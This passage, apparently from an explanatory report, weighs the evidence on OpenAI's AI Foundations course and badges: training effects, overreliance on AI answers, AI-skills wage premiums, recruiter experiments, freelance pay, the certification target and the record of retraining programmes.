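The same study suggests that organisers should be careful about imposing rigid procedures. Earlier in the day, pairs in the afternoon group had to discuss a plan over video and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Their documents were worse than those of pairs who worked however they liked. Many couldn't connect to their partner or ended up working separately, and only 37 of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers classified followed the procedure as intended.

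The evidence over a longer period is less encouraging. *Sophistication in GenAI Use* (Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 713,564 prompts that nearly 4,000 back-office employees of one large firm wrote over eight months in 2025. It found no lasting improvement in how skilfully people used AI after formal training, and no improvement with time either. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the firm's training may have been poor, but it covers months of everyday work, whereas most trials cover a single session.

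Learners' own opinions are a bad substitute for such measurements. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) had journalists write short texts before and after a lesson in prompting. The journalists felt more expert afterwards, but readers' ratings of the texts were mixed. Employers who run AI Foundations should therefore be cautious with end-of-course surveys, since learners may become more confident without doing better work.

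### Knowing when not to trust it

Training can make this problem worse. The best-known example is a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors with 758 BCG consultants. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), and some had GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to write prompts. According to the summary in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), on tasks that suited the model, graders rated the work of consultants with AI over 40% higher in quality than the work of those without it.

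The researchers also designed a task to mislead the model. Consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet appeared to give a clear answer, but details in the interviews changed it. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the overview.

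The likely explanation is that the overview taught people how to get an answer from GPT-4 but not how to tell when it was wrong. A better prompt usually produces a more detailed and persuasive response, and someone who has just learned to write one has an extra reason to trust the result. The experiment didn't test this directly.

Wiles and colleagues found something similar at the same firm a year later. After the tasks, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were more overconfident about its abilities than the control group and worse at predicting which problems it could solve, so using a tool successfully for an afternoon seems to prepare people poorly for the times it fails.

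Telling people about the failures may not be enough. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school pupils eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some pupils first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction.

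Pupils who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, against 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They rejected 37% of the correct answers, against 19%. Overall, they made the right decision about 57% of the time, and the other group about 62%. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of answers in general without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The study had only 36 pupils, so the exact figures are uncertain.

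A longer, practical lesson did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information.

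Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also judged better whether the chatbot's answers were right, and their final scores were modestly higher. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

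Newer models make AI more useful, but people still need to check its work. A 2026 trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota found that recent tools produced better work than earlier ones and improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. A current model might well solve the BCG brand problem too. But when AI makes fewer mistakes, employees get much less practice at spotting them, so courses may have to include deliberate mistakes.

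### Whether practice inside ChatGPT works better

Simo wrote that OpenAI's training was more likely to build skill than click-through courses. This claim combined the idea that people learn more by practising than by reading and clicking with the idea that ChatGPT is a good place to practise because it can give feedback.

The contrast between the Estonian text and the French workshop fits the first idea, although the workshop was also about thirty times as long. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of students learning data science, found that demonstrations and extra time led to clearer prompts, but students still struggled to judge the answers. More practice may therefore improve prompt writing, the easier part of the skill, before it improves people's judgment of the answers.

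A proper test of OpenAI's claim would compare several ways of teaching the same content. *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) describes such a trial with 979 students on an introductory computing course. Some got a short written reminder about good prompting, some read a lesson, some chose between prompts, and some wrote their own prompts and received automated feedback. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for its courses, though it could quite easily assign learners to different versions.

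The evidence is better for the second idea, that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them all without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gain was still there a week later. Students who had used AI to explain concepts did particularly well on a later essay.

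Guidance seems to matter a great deal. Contractor and Reyes also report an earlier comparison of studying with AI, in which the gains on an unaided test were 0.86 standard deviations with guidance and 0.09 without it. That favours a well-structured course in ChatGPT over telling staff to experiment.

AI feedback has also improved performance in a real job. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial company that used AI feedback on call-centre agents to guide their training. Call-handling time fell by 10%, and newer staff improved most. But none of these studies tested training in how to use AI. They support feedback as a method, which is encouraging for OpenAI's design, but they don't show that the course works.

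A chatbot also makes it easy to avoid the practice. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults did a business task with or without an AI assistant, then another exercise without one. Heavy users of the assistant did well on the first task even with little effort, but they did substantially better on the second only if they had worked hard on the first. Those who worked harder may have been more capable to begin with, but the result fits the BCG study, where consultants who had done well with ChatGPT were no better at answering technical questions once they lost access to it.

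A learner who asks ChatGPT to write a whole prompt will probably get a good one but may learn very little. Someone taking AI Foundations can guard against this by writing the prompt first and then asking ChatGPT how to improve it.

Colleagues can also give feedback. *Beyond Training* (2025) found that workers using Copilot strongly preferred learning from experience and from each other to formal training. People don't always prefer the method that teaches them most, but a colleague knows what a good email to a dental practice looks like.

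### How long the skills stay useful

Knowledge of menus and features will go out of date first, often within months. Prompt formulas may last a little longer, but OpenAI has already cut its own from six parts to four. Careful wording will matter less as models get better at interpreting short requests.

Software can also do some of the work of writing a good prompt. Kühl, a researcher at the University of Bayreuth, and co-authors tested PromptPilot, an assistant that helps people improve their prompts. In a randomised experiment with 80 participants and three work-related writing tasks, people with the assistant got significantly better results. A tool like this can remind an employee to state the audience, but the employee still has to know that the supplier's delivery date is only an estimate.

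*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* argues that results still depend on both the technology and how well users write their inputs. The two views are compatible because the skill changes from finding the right words to deciding what to ask for, and people have to keep adjusting as the models change.

Agents also make it more important to define a task well and check the result. A badly defined request in a chat wastes a minute, but an agent might work for two hours on the wrong report. The result is also harder to check, since a twenty-page report with a linked spreadsheet has many more places for a mistake than a short email. Someone who delegates work like this needs to say at the start what the report must contain and know which figures to check first.

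Research on who benefits from AI supports teaching these skills. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. AI raised performance on average, but some people gained far more than others. People's ability to draw useful answers from the model, filter them and verify them predicted their gains, while their grades and prior knowledge did not.

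*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* reached a partly different conclusion. Technical experience was the strongest predictor of success, and experienced students gave clearer context and broke tasks into parts. Hallman and colleagues also found that senior employees used AI more skilfully. Knowing the work, which a one-hour course cannot teach, therefore seems to help people use AI well in many settings.

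General reasoning skills may also stay useful longer than any prompting technique. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University in Italy, who made marketing recommendations for the university shop. Access to ChatGPT raised their marks by almost one point out of five. An exercise in causal reasoning, unrelated to AI, didn't raise marks but led to a wider range of ideas and clearer explanations of when those ideas might fail. Students who had ChatGPT and also did the exercise got both benefits.

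This evidence is indirect. It shows that people who can define and check a task get more from AI, but nobody seems to have followed learners for several years to see whether a short course gave them that ability. Clerc and colleagues followed up after only two days. Even if graduates forget nothing, their advantage may shrink as other people learn the same skills through ordinary use.

An employer with enough staff could collect better evidence about its own course. If the furniture company had 80 people to train, it could randomly choose 40 to take AI Foundations in January and train the rest in April. In March, everyone would correct the same faulty draft, and a manager would mark the results without knowing who had taken the course. If 50% of the untrained group caught the unauthorised promise, 60% in the trained group could easily be luck, but 80% probably wouldn't be.

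## Using the credential to get hired or paid more

OpenAI claimed in its launch post that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without, a gap economists call the AI skills wage premium. The figure probably comes from a comparison of job adverts, so it is of little use for predicting how AI Foundations, a one-hour course, would affect a particular person's pay.

### Where the 50% comes from

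OpenAI linked to research for the claim but didn't name it in the text. The most likely source is the 2025 AI Jobs Barometer from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. It put the wage premium for AI skills at 56%, according to Smart Humain's *PwC AI Jobs Barometer Shows 56% Wage Premium for AI Skills*. PwC raised its figure to 62% in June 2026, in *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills*.

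PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) uses data from more than a billion job adverts, about 41% of them from the United States. It broadly compares the pay for jobs that require specific AI skills with the pay for jobs that don't. In the methodology appendix, PwC explains how it measures jobs' exposure to AI, changes in skills and companies' productivity, but not how it calculates the wage premium, so it is hard to tell how far it compared jobs at the same level and with similar employers.

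That matters because adverts for the same job can differ in much more than whether they ask for AI skills. In a hypothetical example, twenty companies advertise for an office manager, and ten ask for AI skills.

| Employer | Adverts without AI skills | Adverts with AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 8 at $50,000 | 2 at $52,500 |
| Large firms | 2 at $90,000 | 8 at $94,500 |
| Average pay | $58,000 | $86,100 |

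Job adverts that ask for AI skills offer 48% more pay on average than those that don't, mostly because large firms pay more and are also more likely to mention AI. Among small firms the difference is only 5%, and it is the same among large firms. An office manager who takes a course and moves from one small firm to another could therefore hope for $2,500 more, not $28,100. Even that $2,500 might be for experience rather than AI skills, if the adverts that mention AI also ask for more experience.

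The skills in the adverts also often differ from those the course teaches. A company that pays a large premium may want someone who can build an AI system, whereas AI Foundations teaches people to write a clear request and check the answer.

PwC's figure also changes too quickly to be a good measure of what a skill is worth. In the UK the premium rose from 11% in 2024 to 34.2% in 2025, according to Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026). British workers' AI skills are unlikely to have tripled in value in a year. Over the same period, adverts for specialist AI skills rose from about 112,000 to almost 180,000, so much of the increase is probably due to a change in which employers were advertising and for which jobs.

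Estimates of the pay premium are smaller when they compare similar jobs. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) cites earlier research in which adverts that required AI skills offered about 20% more pay than comparable adverts. That is probably a better guide than the 50% figure, although it still measures the pay offered in adverts, not whether people earned more after learning AI skills.

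Using AI at work doesn't seem to raise pay automatically either. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied employment data from about 7,000 Danish workplaces and found that chatbots had raised productivity modestly but pay hardly at all, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*. One possible reason is that employees who finish their work sooner are given more to do.

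### What recruiters do with an AI certificate

Researchers can get around the problem with adverts by inventing applicants who are alike except for their AI skills. In August and September 2025, Stephany and colleagues showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, most of them in Britain and the United States, and asked which candidate in each pair they would rather invite to an interview. The recruiters made 22,195 choices for jobs as office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers.

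Some candidates had no AI skills on their CV. Others listed AI skills without a certificate, or had a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a university or a technology company. One of the company certificates was for an IBM course on Coursera, which is fairly close to what OpenAI offers.

If recruiters had ignored AI skills, they would have picked each of two otherwise similar candidates half the time. They picked candidates with a company certificate 62% of the time and those with a university certificate 61%. They also picked candidates who listed AI skills without a certificate more than half the time. These candidates did slightly worse than certificate holders, but the difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from listing AI skills, with or without a certificate.

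The benefit varied by job. Recruiters chose software engineers who listed AI skills about 60% of the time, and those with a LinkedIn certificate about 71% of the time. For office assistants, the range was roughly 55% to 60%. Graphic designers gained almost nothing from listing AI skills, though certificates helped somewhat. About 44% of the recruiters who judged designers viewed AI skills negatively, compared with 25% of those who judged office assistants.

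Recruiters who used AI at least once a week strongly preferred candidates with AI skills, while those who used it once a month or less chose them only slightly more than half the time. Applicants usually can't find out how often their recruiter uses AI.

AI skills partly made up for other disadvantages. An office assistant aged about 60 without AI skills won 35% of comparisons with a candidate in their early thirties. With an AI certificate from a company or university, the older candidate won about half.

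For office assistants with less formal education, a university certificate multiplied the odds of an invitation by about 2.8, compared with having no AI skills. Listing the skills without a certificate multiplied the odds by 2.5, and a company certificate by 1.9. The first two estimates are too close to support Stephany and colleagues' conclusion that the university certificate clearly beat self-reported skills for this group. The results also give no reason to think a company certificate helps these candidates more than listing their skills.

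The experiment makes AI skills look more important than they would be in most real applications, because the paired CVs were otherwise nearly identical and recruiters had little else to compare. Recruiters also had to choose one CV from each pair, so 62% is not the chance of getting an interview, which may be one in fifty for a popular job. The benefit should shrink as more applicants list the same skills, which is likely with a free course that takes about an hour. Microsoft, which sells AI tools and certifications, funded the research.

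Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent British employers 1,185 applications for real vacancies, some with advanced AI qualifications added at random. The qualifications made no statistically significant difference to how many employers replied, though there were some gains in engineering and marketing.

This experiment also has limits. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), an economics blog, points out that the applications date from 2021, before ChatGPT. Employers also hadn't asked for AI skills in the adverts. And the experiment could have missed a small benefit. If one application in five got a reply, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four percentage points between the two groups.

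The experiment with real employers is a better test than the one with hypothetical choices, but it dates from 2021, which is a long time ago in this field. Together, the two experiments suggest that AI skills help most when the employer wants them and the other candidates are similar. Neither gives much reason to expect the certificate itself to get someone an interview.

### Showing a certificate to employers

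The best evidence on short online certificates comes from an experiment on Coursera. In *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, Athey and Palikot (2024) studied about 880,000 people who earned certificates between September 2022 and March 2023. All came from developing countries or had no college degree, and they had studied business, computer science, data science or information technology. Most had taken a single course, like people with an Academy badge.

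Half of the learners, chosen at random, got up to two messages in the Coursera app encouraging them to add the certificate to LinkedIn, and could do so in two clicks. The others could still add it, but had to copy and paste a link.

Athey and Palikot then looked at the LinkedIn profiles of about 40,000 learners who had given Coursera a link to them. Among those who got no messages, 17% reported a new job within about a year. The messages raised that share by one percentage point. The share reporting a new job related to the certificate rose by 1.2 points, from 13%. Learners whose background gave them a lower chance of finding work gained more.

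An extra percentage point is a small gain, but the messages required almost nothing of learners and led only about three more people in every hundred to share their certificate. If sharing caused the gain, it must have helped those few people a great deal. Athey and Palikot estimate that it raised these learners' chance of a new job by 24 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 50.

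The experiment shows that displaying a certificate can help people find work. It doesn't show that taking a course helps, because everyone in it had already earned a certificate. It also provides no evidence about pay, and the learners were applying for jobs before millions of people had taken short AI courses. Someone with a degree and ten years' experience in London or Chicago should probably expect a smaller benefit from displaying a certificate.

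Adding OpenAI's badge to a LinkedIn profile is still worthwhile. It takes a few minutes, and there is some evidence that this kind of step helps, particularly for people with few other qualifications.

The credential may help less as proof of a particular skill. In an earlier survey cited by Athey and Palikot, 103 human-resources staff liked to see online courses on a CV but thought traditional qualifications were better evidence of specific skills.

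### Whether short credentials pay off

The United States has more than 1.8 million different credentials, counting degrees and high-school diplomas. Nobody could know what each one is worth, and a company can create a new one without showing that it helps anybody. *Companies invent credentials without proof they pay off* (Butrymowicz, 2026) describes what can go wrong.

IronCircle ran cybersecurity boot camps under the names of several universities. It promised students at one university a voucher worth about $400 for CompTIA Security+, a certification exam that employers in the field recognise. In 2025 it quietly stopped giving out the vouchers. When David Young, a student, asked for his, an adviser recommended a new credential of IronCircle's own, which the adviser said was aligned with CompTIA's. A CompTIA spokesman had never heard of it and doubted that the course would prepare people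 for CompTIA's exam. IronCircle closed in June 2026, and many students got neither the training they had paid for nor a refund.

OpenAI's Academy courses are free, so a learner who gets nothing from the badge has lost an hour rather than thousands of dollars. But the boot camp's story shows why it is useful to check whether employers ask for a new credential. "Credentials are only as valuable as they are to the industry," Ali Crawford, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Butrymowicz. A job seeker can check this by searching for the OpenAI badge by name in current adverts for the job they want.

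Strohl (2026), also at Georgetown, is more positive about short credentials in general. *The Role of Nondegree Credentials in Education and Training* reports a Census Bureau analysis of full-time workers with anything from a high-school diploma to a bachelor's degree. About 34% of them have a certificate, certification or licence, and at every level of education these workers earn more on average than those without one. Strohl argues that short credentials can respond to changes at work faster than degrees can. This is a strong argument for them in AI, because OpenAI might release a new model in less time than a university takes to approve a course.

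These figures don't apply directly to an Academy badge. The Census analysis covers licences, which some jobs require by law, and certifications, but not digital badges. It also found an exception: workers with a bachelor's degree and a certificate don't earn more than those with the degree alone. Many office workers who take AI Foundations will already have a bachelor's degree.

Most people with a certification or licence also have a degree. Strohl's colleagues found that about 74% of those in their prime working years had at least an associate degree, and 31% had a graduate degree. This makes it hard to know how much of their higher pay comes from the certification or licence, or whether it would be much help to someone with no other credential.

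The two accounts are compatible. A nurse's licence and a certificate that a boot camp created itself are both short credentials, and an average across all such credentials is a poor guide to either. OpenAI's well-known name may draw a recruiter's attention to its badge, but the badge has no record yet of leading to jobs or higher pay.

### The OpenAI Jobs Platform

OpenAI planned a more direct use for its credentials on the Jobs Platform, the hiring service it had promised alongside them. If employers searched there for certified workers, the credential would clearly be valuable even if few other recruiters had heard of it.

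OpenAI gave no opening date for the platform in its announcement, but a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it could be ready by mid-2026, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI still called the platform "upcoming" and said the new courses were laying its foundation.

OpenAI does not appear to have opened the platform as of early December 2026. That is about six months after the spokesperson's date, although "could be ready" was not a firm promise. The first courses, which were supposed to lead to the hiring service, have been available for a year.

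Indeed and Upwork are both connected with the plan, but OpenAI has said little about what either would do. In the launch post, it said it would keep working with Indeed, one of the largest job sites, to help these efforts "expand opportunity for all". It didn't say whether Indeed would list jobs, recognise the certifications or only give advice.

OpenAI announced a partnership in which Upwork, a freelance marketplace, would help train people in AI and make it easier for businesses to hire those with the right skills. This doesn't mean that an OpenAI credential moves a freelancer up in Upwork's search results.

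LinkedIn already combines training and recruitment. Josh Bersin's *OpenAI Gets Into Job Placement While The Job Market Crashes* (2025) compares OpenAI's plan to LinkedIn, which launched its service for recruiters in 2008 and later bought the training company Lynda.com to build LinkedIn Learning. OpenAI has started with the courses instead, which is harder because it has to persuade people to earn a credential before employers have anywhere to search for it.

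Job seekers also had unanswered questions about the platform. *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Jobs Platform* (Rumage, 2025) mentions privacy and bias. Many people tell ChatGPT about their health, their money and their dislike of their boss, so anyone joining should first find out whether the platform can use those conversations and what an employer will see.

For now, job seekers are better off planning without the platform, and they have no reason to collect badges in the hope that these will be accepted there later.

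### AI-related freelance work

Freelance marketplaces give an unusually direct view of what clients will pay for, because each project has its own advert and price. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of this market. They found that demand was shifting, that clients were combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

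According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects, after the researchers adjusted for the type of work and the month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, which adds 45 cents to a rate of $30 an hour.

AI-related hourly contracts also involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so larger budgets may mostly reflect larger projects. However, dividing the budgets by the hours would not give a freelancer's hourly pay, because the two figures come from different contracts.

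More hours can still be valuable. A freelancer who spends half of every week looking for the next small job might gladly take one long AI project at the usual rate. But a fixed fee that is 50% higher than normal could work out to less per hour than before if the client turns out to expect testing, training and a month of support, so it makes sense to agree on the scope before the price.

Upwork had earlier given a much larger figure, saying in 2025 that AI-related work paid over 40% more per hour, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). One figure measures earnings and the other measures the rates clients post. Even so, the drop to 1.5% looks a lot like the invented office-manager example, where most of the premium disappears once similar jobs are compared.

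The study covers what clients ask for, not what certified freelancers earn. Its figures are also associations, which don't establish cause. For example, clients with large budgets may be more likely to think of using AI. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit when more people want AI-related work, so neither would have hoped for the very small hourly difference, which makes that result more believable.

Credentials may lose some of their value in the freelance market. Research on nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and early 2026, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that AI is making experienced and less experienced freelancers more interchangeable. If a beginner with AI can produce much of what an expert can, clients have less reason to pay extra for a long list of qualifications. They are unlikely to pay a freelancer more for completing an hour-long course that beginners can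 also take.

### Putting the badge on a CV

The badge is most useful when the reader can tell at once what it is. A clear entry for the Academy course might look like this:

> AI Foundations, OpenAI Academy. Digital badge for a short online course and assessment, December 2026. [Link to the Accredible record]

On a CV, the badge belongs under "Training" or "Courses". LinkedIn puts such awards under a heading that includes the word "certifications", so it is worth keeping "digital badge" in the title there. "OpenAI Certified" and "certified by OpenAI in prompt engineering" would both be wrong. A recruiter who follows the link will see the difference and may wonder what else on the CV is exaggerated.

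Someone with a credential from the OpenAI Certified app should copy its exact title from the Credly record. Someone who took the Academy course in the summer of 2026, before badges replaced certificates, should call the award a certificate of completion.

The description of what the applicant does with AI deserves more space than the badge. In the experiment by Stephany and colleagues, the candidates with self-reported skills didn't only list them. Their job histories also contained language that supported the claim, and they did about as well as people with certificates. An employee at the furniture company might write:

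> Drafted about twelve late-delivery emails a week with ChatGPT, and checked each one against the order record and the supplier's latest message.

The second half of that sentence is the more valuable one, since almost anyone can now produce a draft.

A work sample can show that the applicant has caught and corrected a mistake in ChatGPT's work, which the badge can't. It could be a single page with the request, the part of ChatGPT's draft that was wrong, the corrected version and a sentence on why the change mattered. For the late chairs, the applicant would show the promise to deliver on 17 December, the more careful wording that replaced it, and the supplier's message that made the promise unsafe. A recruiter can read this in about two minutes.

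The applicant should invent new names, dates and order details for the sample, and ask permission before using anything that belongs to an employer. Someone who has never had an office job can make up the whole situation, as long as they say so.

AI skills should appear near the top of the CV if the job advert asks for them. If it doesn't, one line is probably enough, since Firpo and colleagues found no overall benefit from qualifications that employers hadn't requested. Graphic designers should be especially careful to show which parts of their portfolio are their own work, because many recruiters in that field dislike AI.

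An employee's manager can already see their work, so a before-and-after record of it would support a request for a pay rise better than the badge. The record could show how long a task took and how many corrections it needed in the month before the course and the month after. Suppose the Friday emails used to take two hours and now take 75 minutes, with no increase in complaints. The employee could offer to take over another part of the late-order process, or to teach the method to colleagues, and ask for higher pay for the larger job.

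### What an employer should ask

Employers have good reason to check claims about skills. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, reports a trial in which an AI interviewed applicants. The AI rated 21% of those who finished the interview "not familiar" with at least one required skill they had listed. Some of those ratings may have been mistaken, but an employer who trusted every CV would probably have interviewed a fair number of people without the skills they claimed.

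A holder of the AI Foundations badge should be able to answer these questions without preparation:

| Question | What to listen for |
|---|---|
| Which OpenAI award is this, and can you send me the link? | The name, title and date on the record match the CV |
| Which task did you practise on during the course? | A real task, with the facts ChatGPT needed to do it properly |
| When did ChatGPT last give you a wrong answer? | A particular mistake, how the candidate found it and what it could have cost |
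| What would you not put into ChatGPT here? | Customer details or confidential documents, and a question about the company's own rules |
| Which part of your job do you do without AI? | A sensible reason, such as a phone call that a supplier will answer honestly only to a person they know |

The third question is probably the most useful, because people who use ChatGPT regularly and check its work will have several examples. Someone who can't think of one has either barely used it or hasn't checked its work.

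A practical exercise gives better evidence than any answer, but it should be short. In the trial, the AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of invited applicants finished it. It cut the recruiters' screening work roughly in half, largely by moving the work onto the applicants, and some good candidates will have decided the job wasn't worth the effort. A small company with twenty applicants could leave the exercise until the interview and spend ten minutes on it.

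The interviewer could give the candidate a supplier's message and ask for an email to the customer. The candidate should be free to use ChatGPT while the interviewer watches to see whether they read the draft before calling it finished.

Employers shouldn't require the badge. A requirement would exclude someone who has used AI carefully for three years and saw no need for an introductory course, while those who met it would have proved very little. Employers can instead advertise for "experience of using AI tools and checking their output", which is what they need, and applicants with the badge can still mention it.

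## Judging whether the programme meets its aims

OpenAI has committed to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, about one person for every fifteen jobs in the United States. This is the one figure it has given outsiders for judging its certifications. A year after the first courses, OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people it has certified. Its larger aim of helping people through changes in their work is harder to measure, and OpenAI could certify 10 million people without achieving it.

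### The 10 million target

"By 2030" could mean the start of that year or the end. From the launch in December 2025, OpenAI would have to certify about 165,000 people a month to finish by the end of 2030, or about 205,000 to finish by the start. At those rates, it would have certified about 2 million people by now for the later deadline, or 2.4 million for the earlier one.

Few programmes grow steadily, and this one was bound to start slowly because it began with invited pilots. But a slow start means OpenAI must certify more people each month later on. If it had certified nobody by now, it would have to certify about 205,000 people a month to meet the later deadline, and about 270,000 a month to meet the earlier one.

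OpenAI has also worded the commitment in different ways. In *AI at Work* (2025), a set of workforce proposals from October 2025, it said it would use the certifications to help 10 million Americans "improve their AI skills". People can improve their skills without earning a certification, so that promise would be easier to keep and much harder to check. OpenAI went back to "certify" in the December launch post. In January, Chaya Nayak, who runs the certifications and the Jobs Platform at OpenAI, repeated the stricter wording to a US House committee (*Testimony of Chaya Nayak*, 2026).

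It is also unclear whether the award for the pilot version of AI Foundations counts towards the total, or only the full OpenAI Certification. Nayak told the committee that the full certification would show more than exposure to the technology. It requires a project that OpenAI has yet to describe, so if only the full certification counts, the total may well be zero.

### What OpenAI has counted so far

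The published figures are all for something other than certifications.

| Date | Figure | What OpenAI or Coursera counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 2 million | People the Academy had helped connect with resources, workshops and communities |
| October 2025 | Over 2 million | "Americans" who had engaged with the Academy |
| January 2026 | Over 2.5 million | People the Academy had helped |
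| September 2026 | Over 4 million | People who had engaged with Academy content |
| Early November 2026 | 38,743 | Enrolments in ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers |

The 4 million figure is the most likely to mislead. It counts people who engaged with Academy content, which could mean finishing a course, attending a workshop or opening a guide. Many of them came to the Academy before June 2026, when OpenAI released AI Foundations there. They also aren't all Americans, because the Academy is open to people all over the world. For the same reason, "people" is a safer description of the first 2 million than "Americans", which OpenAI switched to a month later.

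From January to September 2026, the Academy's total grew by about 1.5 million, or 180,000 a month. If every newcomer had been an American who earned a certification, OpenAI would have been just ahead of the pace it needs for the later deadline but behind the pace for the earlier one.

Counting Academy badges would be more useful than measuring engagement, since badge holders have at least passed an assessment. But OpenAI doesn't class badges as certifications, so they can't count towards the target unless it changes the definition. If OpenAI announces a very large number of certified people, a journalist should first ask whether the figure includes badge holders.

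The teachers' course is less certain to count towards the target. OpenAI launched it as part of the certifications programme, but people who pass its final assessment earn what OpenAI calls a "Virtual Teacher Certificate". Even if that certificate counts, and everyone who enrolled was an American who passed, the course would have certified about as many people in eleven months as the target requires in one week.

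Walmart may have produced more certifications than any other partner, but it hasn't published a count either. If all of its roughly 1.6 million workers in the United States and Canada earned one, that would be about 16% of OpenAI's goal of 10 million. OpenAI will probably have to open the OpenAI Certified app to individuals to get close to that goal.

### The record of retraining

OpenAI's Simo conceded that retraining has a mixed record, which researchers have documented for decades. The better trials give some idea of which programmes work.

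A large randomised trial covered two American programmes, one for adults in general and one for people who had lost their jobs. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica, a research firm, and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to one of three sets of services. They also chose the 28 local areas at random, so the results apply to the programmes nationwide. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015) found that intensive services, such as one-to-one career counselling, raised people's earnings over the follow-up period by $3,300 to $7,100, or 7 to 20%, depending on the data source.

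The trial is much less informative about training. Wilson (2019), in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, argues that the researchers reached no conclusion on whether vocational training works. Wilson was writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for investment in training, but the point matters for anyone who cites the trial for or against a course. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), who reported the 30-month results, say the findings might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding. The trial does support personal help with finding work, which AI Foundations doesn't offer.

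The best results come from "sectoral" programmes, which prepare people for jobs in a particular industry that is hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers. Earnings rose by 12 to 34% after the training, and the gains lasted. They came from moving people into better-paid occupations and industries, not only from getting more people into work.

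One of these programmes, Year Up, gives young adults on low incomes a year of training for jobs in information technology or finance. Researchers tested it with 2,544 people aged 18 to 24 in eight American cities. In the seventh year of the study, those offered a place earned on average $8,251, or 30%, more than the comparison group. The earnings figures come from Evidence-Based Programs' summary, which is mislabelled *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*.

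But choosing a promising industry isn't enough. Straight Talk on Evidence, which reviews trials of social programmes, notes that some sectoral programmes have not worked. In the WorkAdvance trial of four training providers, the most experienced provider produced large and consistent gains, while another produced none.

Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* lists what the successful programmes had in common. They trained people for well-paid jobs, taught certifiable skills that people could take to another employer, and lowered the barriers that kept some groups out of good industries. The table compares these programmes with OpenAI's.

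| | Successful sectoral programmes | OpenAI's courses |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Screening before training starts | Anyone for the Academy, invited organisations for the app |
| Length | Up to a year, full-time | 60–75 minutes for the Academy version of AI Foundations |
| Content | A particular occupation, plus soft skills | General use of AI, mostly through ChatGPT |
| Practical support | Help with problems that stop people attending or working | None that OpenAI mentions |
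| Employers | Help design the training and may offer internships | Advise on content, with no job attached |
| Cost | $5,200–$6,700 a person in WorkAdvance | Free to Academy learners |

The research supports one good argument for OpenAI's programme. In an earlier version of their paper, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2020) suggest that employers provide too little training in transferable skills because rivals can hire the trained workers away. A free credential from an outside organisation avoids this problem, provided other employers trust it.

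OpenAI recommends much of what its own courses lack. In *AI at Work*, it calls partnerships between employers and trainers in the same industry "proven" and proposes local "AI Talent Hubs" to organise them. The hubs would design training with employers, match people with jobs, and help with childcare, transport and flexible schedules. Public programmes would provide much of the money, with contributions from employers, charities and AI companies.

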